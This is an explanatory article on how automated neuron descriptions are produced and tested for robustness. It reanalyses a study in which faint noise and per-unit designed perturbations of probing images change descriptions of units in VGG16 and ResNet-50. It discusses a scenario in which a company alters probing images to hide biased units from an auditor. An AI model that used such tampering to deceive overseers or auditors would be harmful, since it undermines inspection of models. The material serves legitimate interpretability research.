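# Testing the Robustness of Neuron Descriptions

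## How neurons are given descriptions, and what it means to test them like classifiers

A neuron description is a word or short phrase, such as "buses" or "legal terms", for the inputs that make one small part of a neural network respond. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, now produce these descriptions automatically and in very large numbers for image classifiers and language models. They use them to look for parts of a model that respond to faces or skin colour, to compare networks, and to decide which of several hundred thousand parts to examine more closely.

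These uses all assume that the description depends on the part of the network it describes. But it also depends on the images or texts that a researcher happened to run through the network, on the list of candidate words, and often on a second AI model that wrote the phrase. Testing robustness means changing one of these incidental things and checking whether the description stays the same. Image classifiers are tested in a similar way, by adding faint noise to a photograph of a bus and checking whether the classifier still outputs "bus". Unlike the photograph, though, a neuron usually doesn't come with a correct answer.

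### From activations to a phrase

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The number at a given position, for a given input, is the activation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any part of the network whose response to an input is a single number. A unit can be a single neuron, a combination of neurons, or a channel of a convolutional network (one filter that slides across the image and gives an activation at each place). To see when a unit responds, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the unit's activations. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a good description tells a person both which inputs cause a high activation and which do not.

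Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, showed that well-known description methods for image networks follow one procedure:

1. Collect the unit's activations over the whole probing dataset and find the threshold T that only a small share of them exceed.
2. Stretch the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of each image, and mark every pixel where the activation reaches T. The result is a mask.
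3. Compare the masks with each candidate description and return the candidate with the highest similarity.

The first two steps involve only the network and the images. Methods differ in how they measure similarity in step 3.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images that already had labels to measure how well a unit matches a concept. They merged several datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of its images have labels for individual pixels. A unit's mask M contains the pixels where its activation exceeds a threshold, set at the value that 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. For each concept, they compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both M and the concept's labelled region L, divided by the number in at least one of them.

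IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

Suppose a toy probing dataset has 10,000 pixels, of which the threshold leaves 50 marked. Buses cover 100 pixels, including 25 marked ones, and trucks cover 90, including 20 marked ones. The IoU is 25 / (50 + 100 − 25) = 0.20 for "bus" and 20 / (50 + 90 − 20) = 0.17 for "truck", so the unit gets the description "bus". If a little noise in the images moves three marked pixels from a bus to a truck, the IoU for "bus" falls to 22 / 128 = 0.17 and the IoU for "truck" rises to 23 / 117 = 0.20. The description changes to "truck", although the best score is almost the same and 47 of the 50 marked pixels haven't moved. Step 3 keeps only the highest-scoring description and discards its margin over the others, so the description alone doesn't show how close the scores were.

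The best concept's lead over the others varies. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports IoUs of 0.14 for "water", 0.08 for "river" and 0.006 for "blue" for one unit of a scene classifier. Across the 512 units of that layer, the best single concept reached an average IoU of only 0.059. Scores are low partly because a unit marks only 0.5% of the pixels. A concept that covers a fifth of all pixels therefore cannot get much above 0.025, even if every marked pixel lies inside it. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector once its IoU passes 0.04. In an early robustness check, they found that other cutoffs changed how many units counted as detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable.

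They then showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic descriptions and 91% of the human-written ones. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description. Raters also saw only images that activated the unit strongly, so they would have accepted a phrase that fit those images even if it also fit many others.

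A fixed list of concepts has an obvious cost, since a unit that responds to something missing from the list gets a wrong description or none. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the list. Their method, MILAN, keeps the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and searches for the phrase d that maximises

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

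where E is the set of marked images. The first term measures how likely a person would be to write d about these regions, and the second how likely d would be for any unit at all, so that phrases which fit everything lose. Both probabilities come from models that the group trained on 60,000 human annotations, three for each of 20,000 units.

In practice MILAN multiplies the second term by 0.2, because the full penalty produced clumsy phrases. A weight like this can decide the outcome. Suppose "objects" has probability 0.1 for these images and also 0.1 in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.02 for these images and 0.0001 in general. With the full penalty "splashes of water" wins by 5.3 to 0. With the weight of 0.2, "objects" wins by −1.8 to −2.1. (The numbers are invented, but vague phrases such as "similar color patterns" do appear among the failures that Hernandez and colleagues list.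 So does a unit for brass instruments that MILAN described as noodle dishes.)

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) dropped both the pixel labels and the hard threshold. It averages a unit's activation over each image, then uses CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space, to score how well each candidate word fits the image. The description is the word whose scores across all the images best match the unit's activations. The similarity measure that worked best in the paper's tests, SoftWPMI, is related to MILAN's formula but gives each image a probability between 0 and 1 of belonging to the unit's set of highly activating images. CLIP-Dissect therefore replaces the first two steps with an average and keeps the third. Its candidates are normally the 20,000 most common English words, and any collection of images can serve as the probing dataset.

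### The same idea in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used one language model to describe the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. For each neuron, the researchers run 50,000 texts through the network and show GPT-4 the 20 with the highest activations, and GPT-4 writes a short description. In the next step, called simulation, a second copy of GPT-4 gets the description and some text, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which ranges from −1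 to 1 and measures the strength and direction of their linear relationship.

Neurons do not activate on most text, so a random sample is a poor test of a description. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random passages, a method called top-and-random scoring. OpenAI, which released the results, found that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on text unlike the test passages, because it only describes a correlation.

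One reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items out of a long list. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the layer's activations x become

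c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The product Mᵀc then has to reproduce x. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of c, which pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of c is a feature, and researchers describe it just as they would a neuron. The first five features in one dictionary show the range of results. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 under simulation, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which is worse than a description that predicts nothing.

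An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, and simulation takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tasks that take less. In detection, a language model reads the description and a set of texts, and picks the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A description that names the right tokens but misses the contexts in which they activate the feature scores well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. For some other tasks, the paper reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating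 characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Typical accuracy scores are useful for ranking descriptions against each other, but they are weak evidence that a description tells a reader when a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and takes this as a sign that most of its descriptions are faithful, which seems generous. Paulo and colleagues compared design choices on 100 activating and 100 silent examples per feature, so guessing would score 0.5. In ordinary text, they estimate, fewer than one context in 10,000 activates a given feature. A description that is wrong about a quarter of each kind of text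 would therefore wrongly flag about 2,500 of 10,000 ordinary contexts and correctly flag about one at most.

### What a classifier test has and a description test lacks

The word "classifier" can refer to three different things. Bau and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier and measure how well it picks out the pixels that show a concept such as a bus. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as the classifier, which sorts texts into those that activate the unit and those that don't. Robustness testing treats the whole description method as a classifier that takes a unit and a probing dataset as input and outputs a phrase. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related comparison, calling neuron description an inverse of machine learning, because ordinary training starts from a concept, in the form of labelled examples,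 and searches for a network that fits it, while a description method starts from the network and searches for the concept.

A robustness test of an image classifier has an input (a photograph), an allowed perturbation (say, no pixel may change by more than a small amount), a known right answer (the photograph shows a bus) and an error rate (the share of perturbed photographs that the classifier gets wrong). For a description method, the input includes every image in the probing dataset, and one change to that dataset can affect all the units of a network at once. An allowed perturbation is still fairly easy to define, but there is usually no list of right descriptions from which to compute an error rate. A tester can instead compute a change rate, the share of tested units whose description differs before and after the perturbation.

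A change rate measures stability, which is whether a unit keeps its description when something arbitrary changes. It does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the description is true of the unit. A method that described every unit of every network as "object" would have a change rate of zero under any perturbation, but its descriptions would be uninformative. In a less extreme case, Mu and Andreas found a unit that Network Dissection describes as "bullring", though it responds to sports fields in general. That description would be misleading even if it stayed the same under every change of the images.

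Instability does not prove a description false either. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three methods that estimate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction, using models simple enough to reveal the true contributions. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions at random points around the input, was the least robust of the three but also the most accurate. The same could be true of neuron descriptions. A method with a large vocabulary may switch between "sofa" and "couch", both correct, while a method limited to ten words never switches. A change rate that counts every new string as a failure will then make the better method look worse. Comparing meanings instead of strings helps with synonyms, but it requires another model whose judgements need checking.

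In a few special settings, the correct description of a unit is known. Each unit in the final layer of an image classifier signals one class, so its correct description is the name of that class. On 267 such units in a scene classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found that Network Dissection returned the exact name 44% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 58%. Researchers can also build artificial units with a known meaning. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such test of a method called SASC, which recovered the correct description for 88% of artificial text units, but only about 67% when the researchers restricted the texts available to it or added heavy noise to the units. This is closer to a classifier's robustness test than most work on real neurons, because the drop measures lost correct answers and not just changes in wording. However, Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the choice of texts inflated the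 method's scores, and an artificial unit that responds to one clean concept is probably much easier to describe than a real one.

The faithfulness of an ordinary unit's description has to be judged by how well it predicts the unit's activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. A robustness study that reported only how often those descriptions changed would have measured GPT-4's consistency and missed these errors.

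### Which changes should matter

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), which covers methods that explain single predictions, lists three things a tester can vary: the input, the model and the method's settings. With neuron descriptions, there are more things to vary. For each of them, some changes should affect the result and others should not.

| What the tester changes | The result should stay the same | The result should change |
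|---|---|---|
| Probing dataset | Faint noise on the images; a fresh sample from the same source | Images paired with the activations of another unit |
| Single input | A rewording that leaves the unit's activation as it was | An edit that removes what the unit responds to |
| Network | Tiny weight changes that leave its behaviour intact | Random weights in place of the learned ones |
| Describing model | A different random seed or an equivalent prompt | No case: the unit is the same |
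| Concept labels | Harmless differences in how annotators drew a region | Wrong labels, which should lower the score |
| Scorer | An equally good judge; other test texts from the same source | A description that belongs to another unit |

A method that gives the description "object" to every neuron can pass a test from the middle column. Adding a test from the right-hand column solves this problem, because the method will also give that description to neurons in a network with random weights.

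Several cells depend on judgement calls. In the row for the describing model, someone has to decide what counts as "equivalent". The prompt in *ADAG* (2026), for example, includes a note that a neuron's activation can depend only on words that come earlier in the text. A prompt without the note might well yield a different description, and the difference would come from a missing fact about language models. Using a larger concept set requires a similar judgement. For the final layer of an image classifier, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close CLIP-Dissect's descriptions came to the true class names, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.42 with 3,000 candidate words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves as candidates. Many descriptions must have changed between these sets, mostly for the better.

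Replacing the probing dataset is even harder to place in the table. With the same 20,000 words, the average was 0.37 when the images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, and 0.53 when they came from ImageNet, the source of the network's training images. So the two sets must give different descriptions for many units. It is clear which set to prefer in this case, but it would not be for a hidden unit, which may respond to different things in different kinds of images. Two different descriptions could then both be right, each for its own images.

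A method's output can change even when its input is not perturbed, so the easiest baseline is to rerun the method on the same data. LIME draws new random points at every call, so it can give two different explanations for the same prediction, and a language model that samples its words can also vary between runs. A change rate of 20% after adding noise means little if two runs on the original data already differ for 15% of units.

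### Earlier tests on pixel maps

These problems came up before anyone tested neuron descriptions, first with attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which explain one prediction by highlighting the pixels that mattered for it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that a person could not see and that did not change the predicted class, but that moved the highlighted region as far as possible. They succeeded with all three kinds of map they tried. As a baseline, they changed each pixel up or down at random by the same amount, to separate the effect of a deliberately chosen change from the effect of any noise of that size.

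Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the same worry into a number. For an input x, they search nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where f(x) is the attribution map, so that a high value means the map can change a lot under a small change of the input. One altered photograph of a bull mastiff left the network's confidence at 0.7307 instead of 0.7308 and gave a remarkably different map.

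They also raised an objection to their own test, which is that the explanation perhaps should change if the network itself reacts to background noise. They argue that a map can reasonably include the noise when someone is debugging the network, because the network used it, but that someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs a map that ignores it. The same question applies to units. When faint noise in the images changes a unit's activations a great deal, a new description may be accurate, and the unit may be fragile rather than the description method. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to record the activations as well as the descriptions.

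None of these changes should matter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead tested changes that should alter a saliency map. It replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and separately trained a network on shuffled labels, then compared the maps with the originals. Plain gradient maps changed. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which is a simple filter. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it is perfectly stable under any change to it, much as the "object" method is.

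Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed the verdict on Guided Backpropagation but kept the principle that an explanation has to depend on the model. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight it. When they trained a network to tell whether the lower half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They could also check that maps were correct in tasks like this, but only because they had designed the tasks so that the answer was known. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) also argues that a method can fail the randomisation test even when its explanations depend on the model.

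Attribution researchers have since moved towards asking for several kinds of evidence together. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) requires at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Robustness testing came late to neuron descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues carried out the first robustness analysis of description methods in 2023, using altered probing images. To show why this matters in practice, they imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to particular skin colours but has to rely on probing images supplied by the company under audit. A company with a biased model would have a motive to tamper with those images.

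## Adding noise and designed changes to the probing images

An auditor who relies on a company's own images would have to inspect them for tampering, which only catches visible changes. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether changes too faint to notice can alter the description a unit gets. Their paper, from the University of California San Diego, appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2023.

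The experiments changed only the probing images, not the network or the description method. One set added random noise, which can also occur by accident when images are sent over a poor connection. Another added a faint pattern, computed for each image and designed to give one chosen unit a different description.

Most of the results come from VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The researchers also used ResNet-50, a deeper classifier trained on ImageNet. The units are channels in both models. The two description methods were Network Dissection, which picks the labelled concept that overlaps most with a unit's mask, and MILAN, which writes a phrase for the 15 images that activate a unit most. Network Dissection ran on the 63,296 images of Broden and MILAN on 36,500 images from Places365, so part of any difference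 between the methods could come from the images. The researchers did not include CLIP-Dissect, which already existed and which two of the three had designed.

### Deciding when a description has changed

For Network Dissection, a unit counts as changed if it gets a different concept. MILAN writes free-form phrases, and slightly different phrases can mean the same thing. The group therefore compared the phrases before and after with F1-BERT, a similarity score that matches the words of two texts using vectors from the language model BERT. Identical phrases score 1. To find a cutoff, they judged by hand whether the phrases in 500 random pairs had the same meaning, then chose the score at which there were as many false positives as false negatives, which was 0.642. A MILAN description counts as changed if it scores at or below that cutoff.

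| Before | After | F1-BERT | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vehicle windows" | "car windows" | 0.942 | same |
| "doors" | "wall" | 0.858 | same |
| "the top of round objects" | "circular shaped objects" | 0.659 | same |
| "containers" | "circular object" | 0.638 | changed |
| "blue areas in pictures" | "blue skies" | 0.552 | changed |
| "vertical lines" | "fencing" | 0.327 | changed |

Some of these verdicts look wrong. The door and wall pair passes as the same description, although a door is not a wall. "Vertical lines" and "fencing" could easily both describe one unit, but that pair has the lowest score in the table.

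The cutoff produces equal numbers of false alarms and missed changes on the 500 pairs, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. On other pairs, the total may be wrong. Suppose that 250 of the 500 pairs had really changed and that the cutoff misclassified 50 in each direction. The count would still be 250. In another 500 pairs with only 50 real changes, the same error rates would produce 40 correct detections and 90 false alarms, so the count would be 130 instead of 50. These numbers are invented because Srivastava and colleagues do not report how many pairs the cutoff misclassified. The distortion is probably smaller under weak noise, because a phrase that stays the same word for word scores 1 and is always classified correctly.

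It also helps to know what a score of 0.642 means. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, notes that raw scores fall in a narrow range and are hard to read. It therefore offers a rescaled version,

R̂ = (R − b) / (1 − b)

where R is the raw score and b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. On this scale, two unrelated sentences score about 0. Srivastava and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but they report 0.27 for "birds" against "human faces", which suggests the rescaled one.

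The MILAN paper, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, measured how well people's descriptions of the same unit agree when they see the same images, and found average agreement between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. Agreement between MILAN's descriptions and people's, on networks it had not seen in training, was between 0.31 and 0.38. If both papers scale the score in the same way, descriptions from two people who look at identical clean images usually score far below 0.642 and would count as changed under the cutoff. MILAN's descriptions of a unit should agree with each other more than two people's do, so this doesn't make the cutoff useless, but a score below it is weak evidence that the later description is worse than the earlier one.

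### Random noise

The images have colour values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically moves a value by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and a standard deviation of 0.05 moves it by about 13. According to the paper, the images look unchanged even at 0.05. The table shows the share of units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG16, whose description changed when every probing image contained noise.

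| Method and type of noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN, Gaussian | 18.4% | 28.7% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 41.8% |
| Network Dissection, Gaussian | 0.8% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| Network Dissection, uniform | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 13.9% | 21.7% |
| Network Dissection, Bernoulli | 0.4% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 41.6% |

The abstract's headline figure, that noise of 0.02 changes up to 28% of descriptions, is MILAN's. For Network Dissection the same noise changes 6%.

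There are at least two possible reasons for the gap. The first is that MILAN bases a description on 15 images, so a few swaps among them can matter, while Network Dissection adds up overlaps across the whole of Broden. The second is that MILAN's phrase comes from another neural network, which takes the 15 images as input and apparently received the noisy copies in these tests. The noise could have changed this network's output even where the unit under study responded exactly as before. Network Dissection doesn't have this problem when it uses Broden, because people drew the concept labels in advance. One could separate the two effects by taking the top images and masks from the noisy run but giving the describing network clean copies of those images. Srivastava and colleagues did not do this, so it isn't clear how much of MILAN's 28.7%, if any, comes from changes in the units' responses.

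For Network Dissection, the type of noise matters as much as its strength. At a strength of 0.02, uniform noise changed six units, while Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 64. The type of noise matters less for MILAN. At a strength of 0.05, its average F1-BERT score in conv5_3 was 0.74 with Gaussian noise, 0.80 with uniform noise and 0.73 with Bernoulli noise.

Descriptions changed more in deeper layers. With Gaussian noise of 0.05, Network Dissection gave a new concept to no units in conv2_2, 0.8% in conv3_3, 6.1% in conv4_3 and 17.8% in conv5_3. MILAN showed a milder version of the same trend, with its average score falling from 0.84 in conv1_2 to 0.81 in conv3_3 and about 0.74 in both conv4_3 and conv5_3. This may be because noise grows as it passes through more layers, or because deeper units tend to get more specific concepts, which may have closer alternatives. These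 results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Adding noise to only some of the images also changes descriptions. With noise of 0.05 in a fifth of the images, Network Dissection changed 4.5% of its descriptions in conv5_3 and MILAN changed 16.2%. With noise in four fifths of the images, the rates were 15.4% and 27.3%. MILAN's rate jumped to 41.8% when all the images were noisy, which the paper doesn't explain. Clean images among the top 15 may help the describing network, but that is a guess.

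### Changes designed for a particular unit

Random noise pushes a unit in no particular direction. The designed perturbation starts from the concept that the unit currently has, the source, and a concept that it should get instead, the target. For a given unit, it minimises

A(source) − A(target)

where A is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show the concept. No colour value may move by more than a limit ε. If the source is "bus" and the target is "bed", the unit ends up responding less to buses and more to beds.

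The same perturbation works against both description methods because this objective does not include their similarity formulas. The objective requires knowing which pixels show each concept. Broden has labels for this, but for MILAN the group used the masks of units from a clean run instead.

The paper's main example is unit 191 in conv5_3, which Network Dissection describes as "bus", with an IoU of 0.15. The group altered 2,532 images, or 4% of Broden. With ε at 2/255, which limits the change in each value to two brightness steps, the IoU for "bus" fell to 0.10 but the description stayed the same. At 3/255 the description changed to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. It could also be changed to "food" at 5/255, with an IoU of 0.11. For MILAN, altering 800 images, again at 3/255, changed the description from "buses" to "beds".

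In the larger tests on Network Dissection, the group altered less than 10% of the images. They chose this figure because most concepts appear in less than 5% of Broden, so they seem to have altered nearly every image that shows the source or the target. An auditor who searched the resulting dataset for unaltered images of buses might not find any.

When any new description counted as a success (the untargeted setting), the perturbation changed the descriptions of 70.6% of the tested units in conv5_3 at 2/255 and 96.1% at both 4/255 and 6/255. In the last stage of ResNet-50, it changed 79.4% at 2/255 and 98.6% at the higher limits. Producing a particular target description was harder. The success rate in conv5_3 was 7.8%, 49.0% and 56.9% at the three limits, and in the last stage of ResNet-50 it was 32.4% at 6/255.

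Srivastava and colleagues compared these results with noise of about the same size, which is the right control. The designed perturbation was limited to 6/255, or about 0.024. In conv5_3, Bernoulli noise applied to every image changed 12.5% of the Network Dissection descriptions at 0.02 and 21.7% at 0.03. The designed perturbation changed 96.1% while altering less than a tenth of the images. In conv2_2, noise changed no descriptions, while the designed perturbation changed 38.8%. The direction of the change to the images clearly matters as well as its size.

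For MILAN, the average score in conv5_3 fell to 0.47 at 6/255, well below the cutoff. Targeted changes succeeded for at most 40% of units in VGG16, and their effect depended oddly on the number of altered images. For unit 191, the description moved away from "beds" again once the group altered more than 400 images. The group suggests that altering too many images begins to affect the unit's response to unrelated concepts.

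Three variations show what the perturbation depends on:

- **Only lowering the source.** If the perturbation merely reduces the response to the source concept and ignores the target, the success rate in conv5_3 at 6/255 is 53.9% instead of 96.1%.
- **No access to the pixel labels.** With masks from a clean run in place of Broden's labels, it is 46.2% in conv5_3 and 13.5% in conv4_3. The main text of the paper gives more than 60% for the higher layers, which doesn't fit the appendix.
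- **A hardened network.** For a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input, the rates in the third stage were 41.2%, 76.0% and 88.0% at the three limits, against 75.3%, 98.6% and 98.6% for the ordinary network.

The group also sorted the results by type of concept. On VGG16, the untargeted perturbation changed every tested unit whose concept was an object, a part of an object, a scene or a material. Colour and texture units were more robust. This might be because a colour covers large areas of many images and is hard to push below competing concepts. But colour and texture units are also more common in early layers, which are more robust in general. The comparison doesn't hold the layer fixed, so the difference may have little to do with the type of concept.

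Finally, the group checked whether an auditor could detect the altered images through a drop in the network's accuracy. For unit 191 with MILAN, accuracy on the probing images fell by less than 2%. This is weak evidence that the changes are hard to detect, because only 800 of the 36,500 images were altered, so accuracy could fall by at most 2.2 percentage points even if the network got every altered image wrong. An auditor who suspected particular images could measure accuracy on those alone, and the paper's figure doesn't rule out a large drop there.

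### How many units the percentages cover

The paper gives percentages without the number of units behind them, but the percentages limit what that number could be. Layer conv5_3 has 512 channels, and the noise results all correspond to whole numbers of channels out of 512. For example, 28.71% is 147 channels and 6.055% is 31. The results for the designed perturbation don't fit 512 units, because the reported 70.59% falls between 361 changes (70.51%) and 362 (70.70%). The smallest number of units that fits all six of the designed perturbation's percentages for conv5_3 is 51.

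The same calculation gives 44, 49, 43 and 47 units for the four other layers of VGG16 in these tests, and roughly 48 to 105 for the stages of ResNet-50, which have 256 to 2,048 channels each. It gives 13 units for the variation that only lowers the source in conv5_3, and 39 for the one without pixel labels.

The table adds 95% confidence intervals, computed with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

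| Test in conv5_3 | Changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Gaussian noise 0.02 | 31 of 512 | 6.1% | 4.3–8.5% |
| Network Dissection, Gaussian noise 0.05 | 90 of 512 | 17.6% | 14.5–21.1% |
| MILAN, Gaussian noise 0.02 | 147 of 512 | 28.7% | 25.0–32.8% |
| MILAN, Gaussian noise 0.05 | 214 of 512 | 41.8% | 37.6–46.1% |
| Network Dissection, untargeted, 2/255 | 36 of 51 | 70.6% | 57.0–81.3% |
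| Network Dissection, untargeted, 6/255 | 49 of 51 | 96.1% | 86.8–98.9% |
| Network Dissection, targeted, 6/255 | 29 of 51 | 56.9% | 43.3–69.5% |

The claim that the designed perturbation can change more than 80% of descriptions holds, at least for this layer. The claim of a targeted success rate above 50% in higher layers has weaker support. The interval for conv5_3 extends down to 43%, and the rates for conv4_3 and every stage of ResNet-50 are below 50%.

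The intervals need some care. The noise tests covered all the channels in the layer, so there is no sampling error in the statement that 31 of them changed. The interval only means something if one treats these 512 units as a sample of units in similar networks. A more direct check on the noise results comes from the paper's appendix, where two tables report the same Gaussian test. At 0.02 the counts are 31 and 30, and at 0.05 they are 90 and 91. These are probably two separate draws of the noise, and if so, the rate hardly depends on the draw. (It could still be a different set of units each time.)

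The 51 units are a sample of the layer, and the paper doesn't explain how the group chose them. The intervals are about right if the choice was random. But if the group picked units with clear descriptions, or units whose concepts had enough images, the rate for the whole layer could be higher or lower, and no formula can correct for that. The intervals also leave out a larger uncertainty, which is whether these two classifiers, both convolutional, are typical of other models.

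The noise tests and the designed tests also measure different things. In the noise tests, one altered set of images changed 90 of 512 descriptions. In the designed tests, Srivastava and colleagues computed a separate set of altered images for each unit. The 96.1% result therefore shows that almost any unit is vulnerable when someone alters the images for that unit alone, not that one altered dataset can change 96.1% of the descriptions. A company that wants to hide its skin-colour units has to hand over a single dataset that works for all of them, and the researchers did not test how many units one dataset can disguise.

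### Is the new description wrong?

The designed perturbation works by changing the unit's activations. Afterward, unit 191 responds to beds in the altered images, and the IoU for "bed" is higher than the IoU for "bus" was before. Network Dissection is designed to find the concept that best matches the unit's activations on the given images, and it did that correctly.

The description is wrong about ordinary images, on which the unit still responds to buses. The auditor wants to know how the unit behaves on those images, so the error has serious consequences for the audit. But the error comes mostly from the network, which responds to faint patterns that people don't see. This was a known weakness of image classifiers long before anyone described their units automatically. The hardened ResNet-50 supports this reading. With the same description method and the same limit of 2/255 on the changes,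 the rate fell from 75.3% to 41.2% because the network was less sensitive.

The results for random noise are harder to interpret. The new descriptions may fit activations that changed substantially, or the noise may only have switched the description between two concepts with nearly equal scores. The paper reports the descriptions but not how much the activations changed, so readers cannot tell which happened.

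*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the SAE features of a CLIP image encoder on 10,000 pairs of images, each with an original and a successfully attacked version. It first checks that the attack still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, because otherwise a difference between the features might come from reconstruction errors. A noise test on neuron descriptions could similarly report the activations before and after adding noise.

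A new description may also be no worse than the old one. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a newer description method, scores descriptions by how well the unit's activations separate images of the described thing from other images. For one unit that responds to snakes, CLIP-Dissect returns "python" and another method, INVERT, returns "turtle". Both score 0.99 out of 1. A switch between these two words would raise the change rate, though by this score nothing was lost. (A person would still prefer "python", which says something about the score as well.)

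A better test would score each description produced from the altered images on clean images. "Bed" would score poorly for unit 191, which would show that the designed perturbation produced a false description. For the 90 units whose descriptions changed under noise, the new descriptions could score well or poorly.

### What to compare the change rates with

The useful baseline for Network Dissection is the change rate on a fresh set of clean images from the same source, which Srivastava and colleagues do not report. A rerun on the same images would not help, because the method involves no random choices and should return the same concepts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later paper by two of the three researchers, resampled clean images and found Network Dissection more stable than CLIP-Dissect.

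Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, had earlier made this comparison for a related kind of method, which starts from a few dozen example images of a concept, such as stripes. One of the methods they attacked, faceted feature visualisation, generates a picture that strongly activates a given unit and steers the picture towards the concept. They altered the example images so that the network's internal response to them resembled its response to unrelated images. They then measured how much the generated pictures had changed, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which is small when two sets of images look alike. The attacked run's distances from two clean runs were 1.39 and 1.34. The distance between the two clean runs, which used different example images of the same concept, was 0.26, which gives a baseline for how much the pictures vary without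 an attack.

Brown and Kvinge also tried plain Gaussian noise, using TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a class such as zebra. In one layer, the score for stripes fell from 0.90 to 0.62 with noise in the example images, and to 0.39 with an attack aimed at that layer. In a later layer, noise had almost no effect (0.68 before, 0.67 after). They concluded that these methods are brittle even without an attacker.

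Another missing comparison is with the margin between the best concept's score and the next one's. If noise moves every score by less than half of this margin, the description cannot change, because the best score falls by less than half the margin and every other score rises by less than half. If a unit scores 0.021 for one concept and 0.020 for another, very small changes in the scores can change its description, and neither description is very informative.

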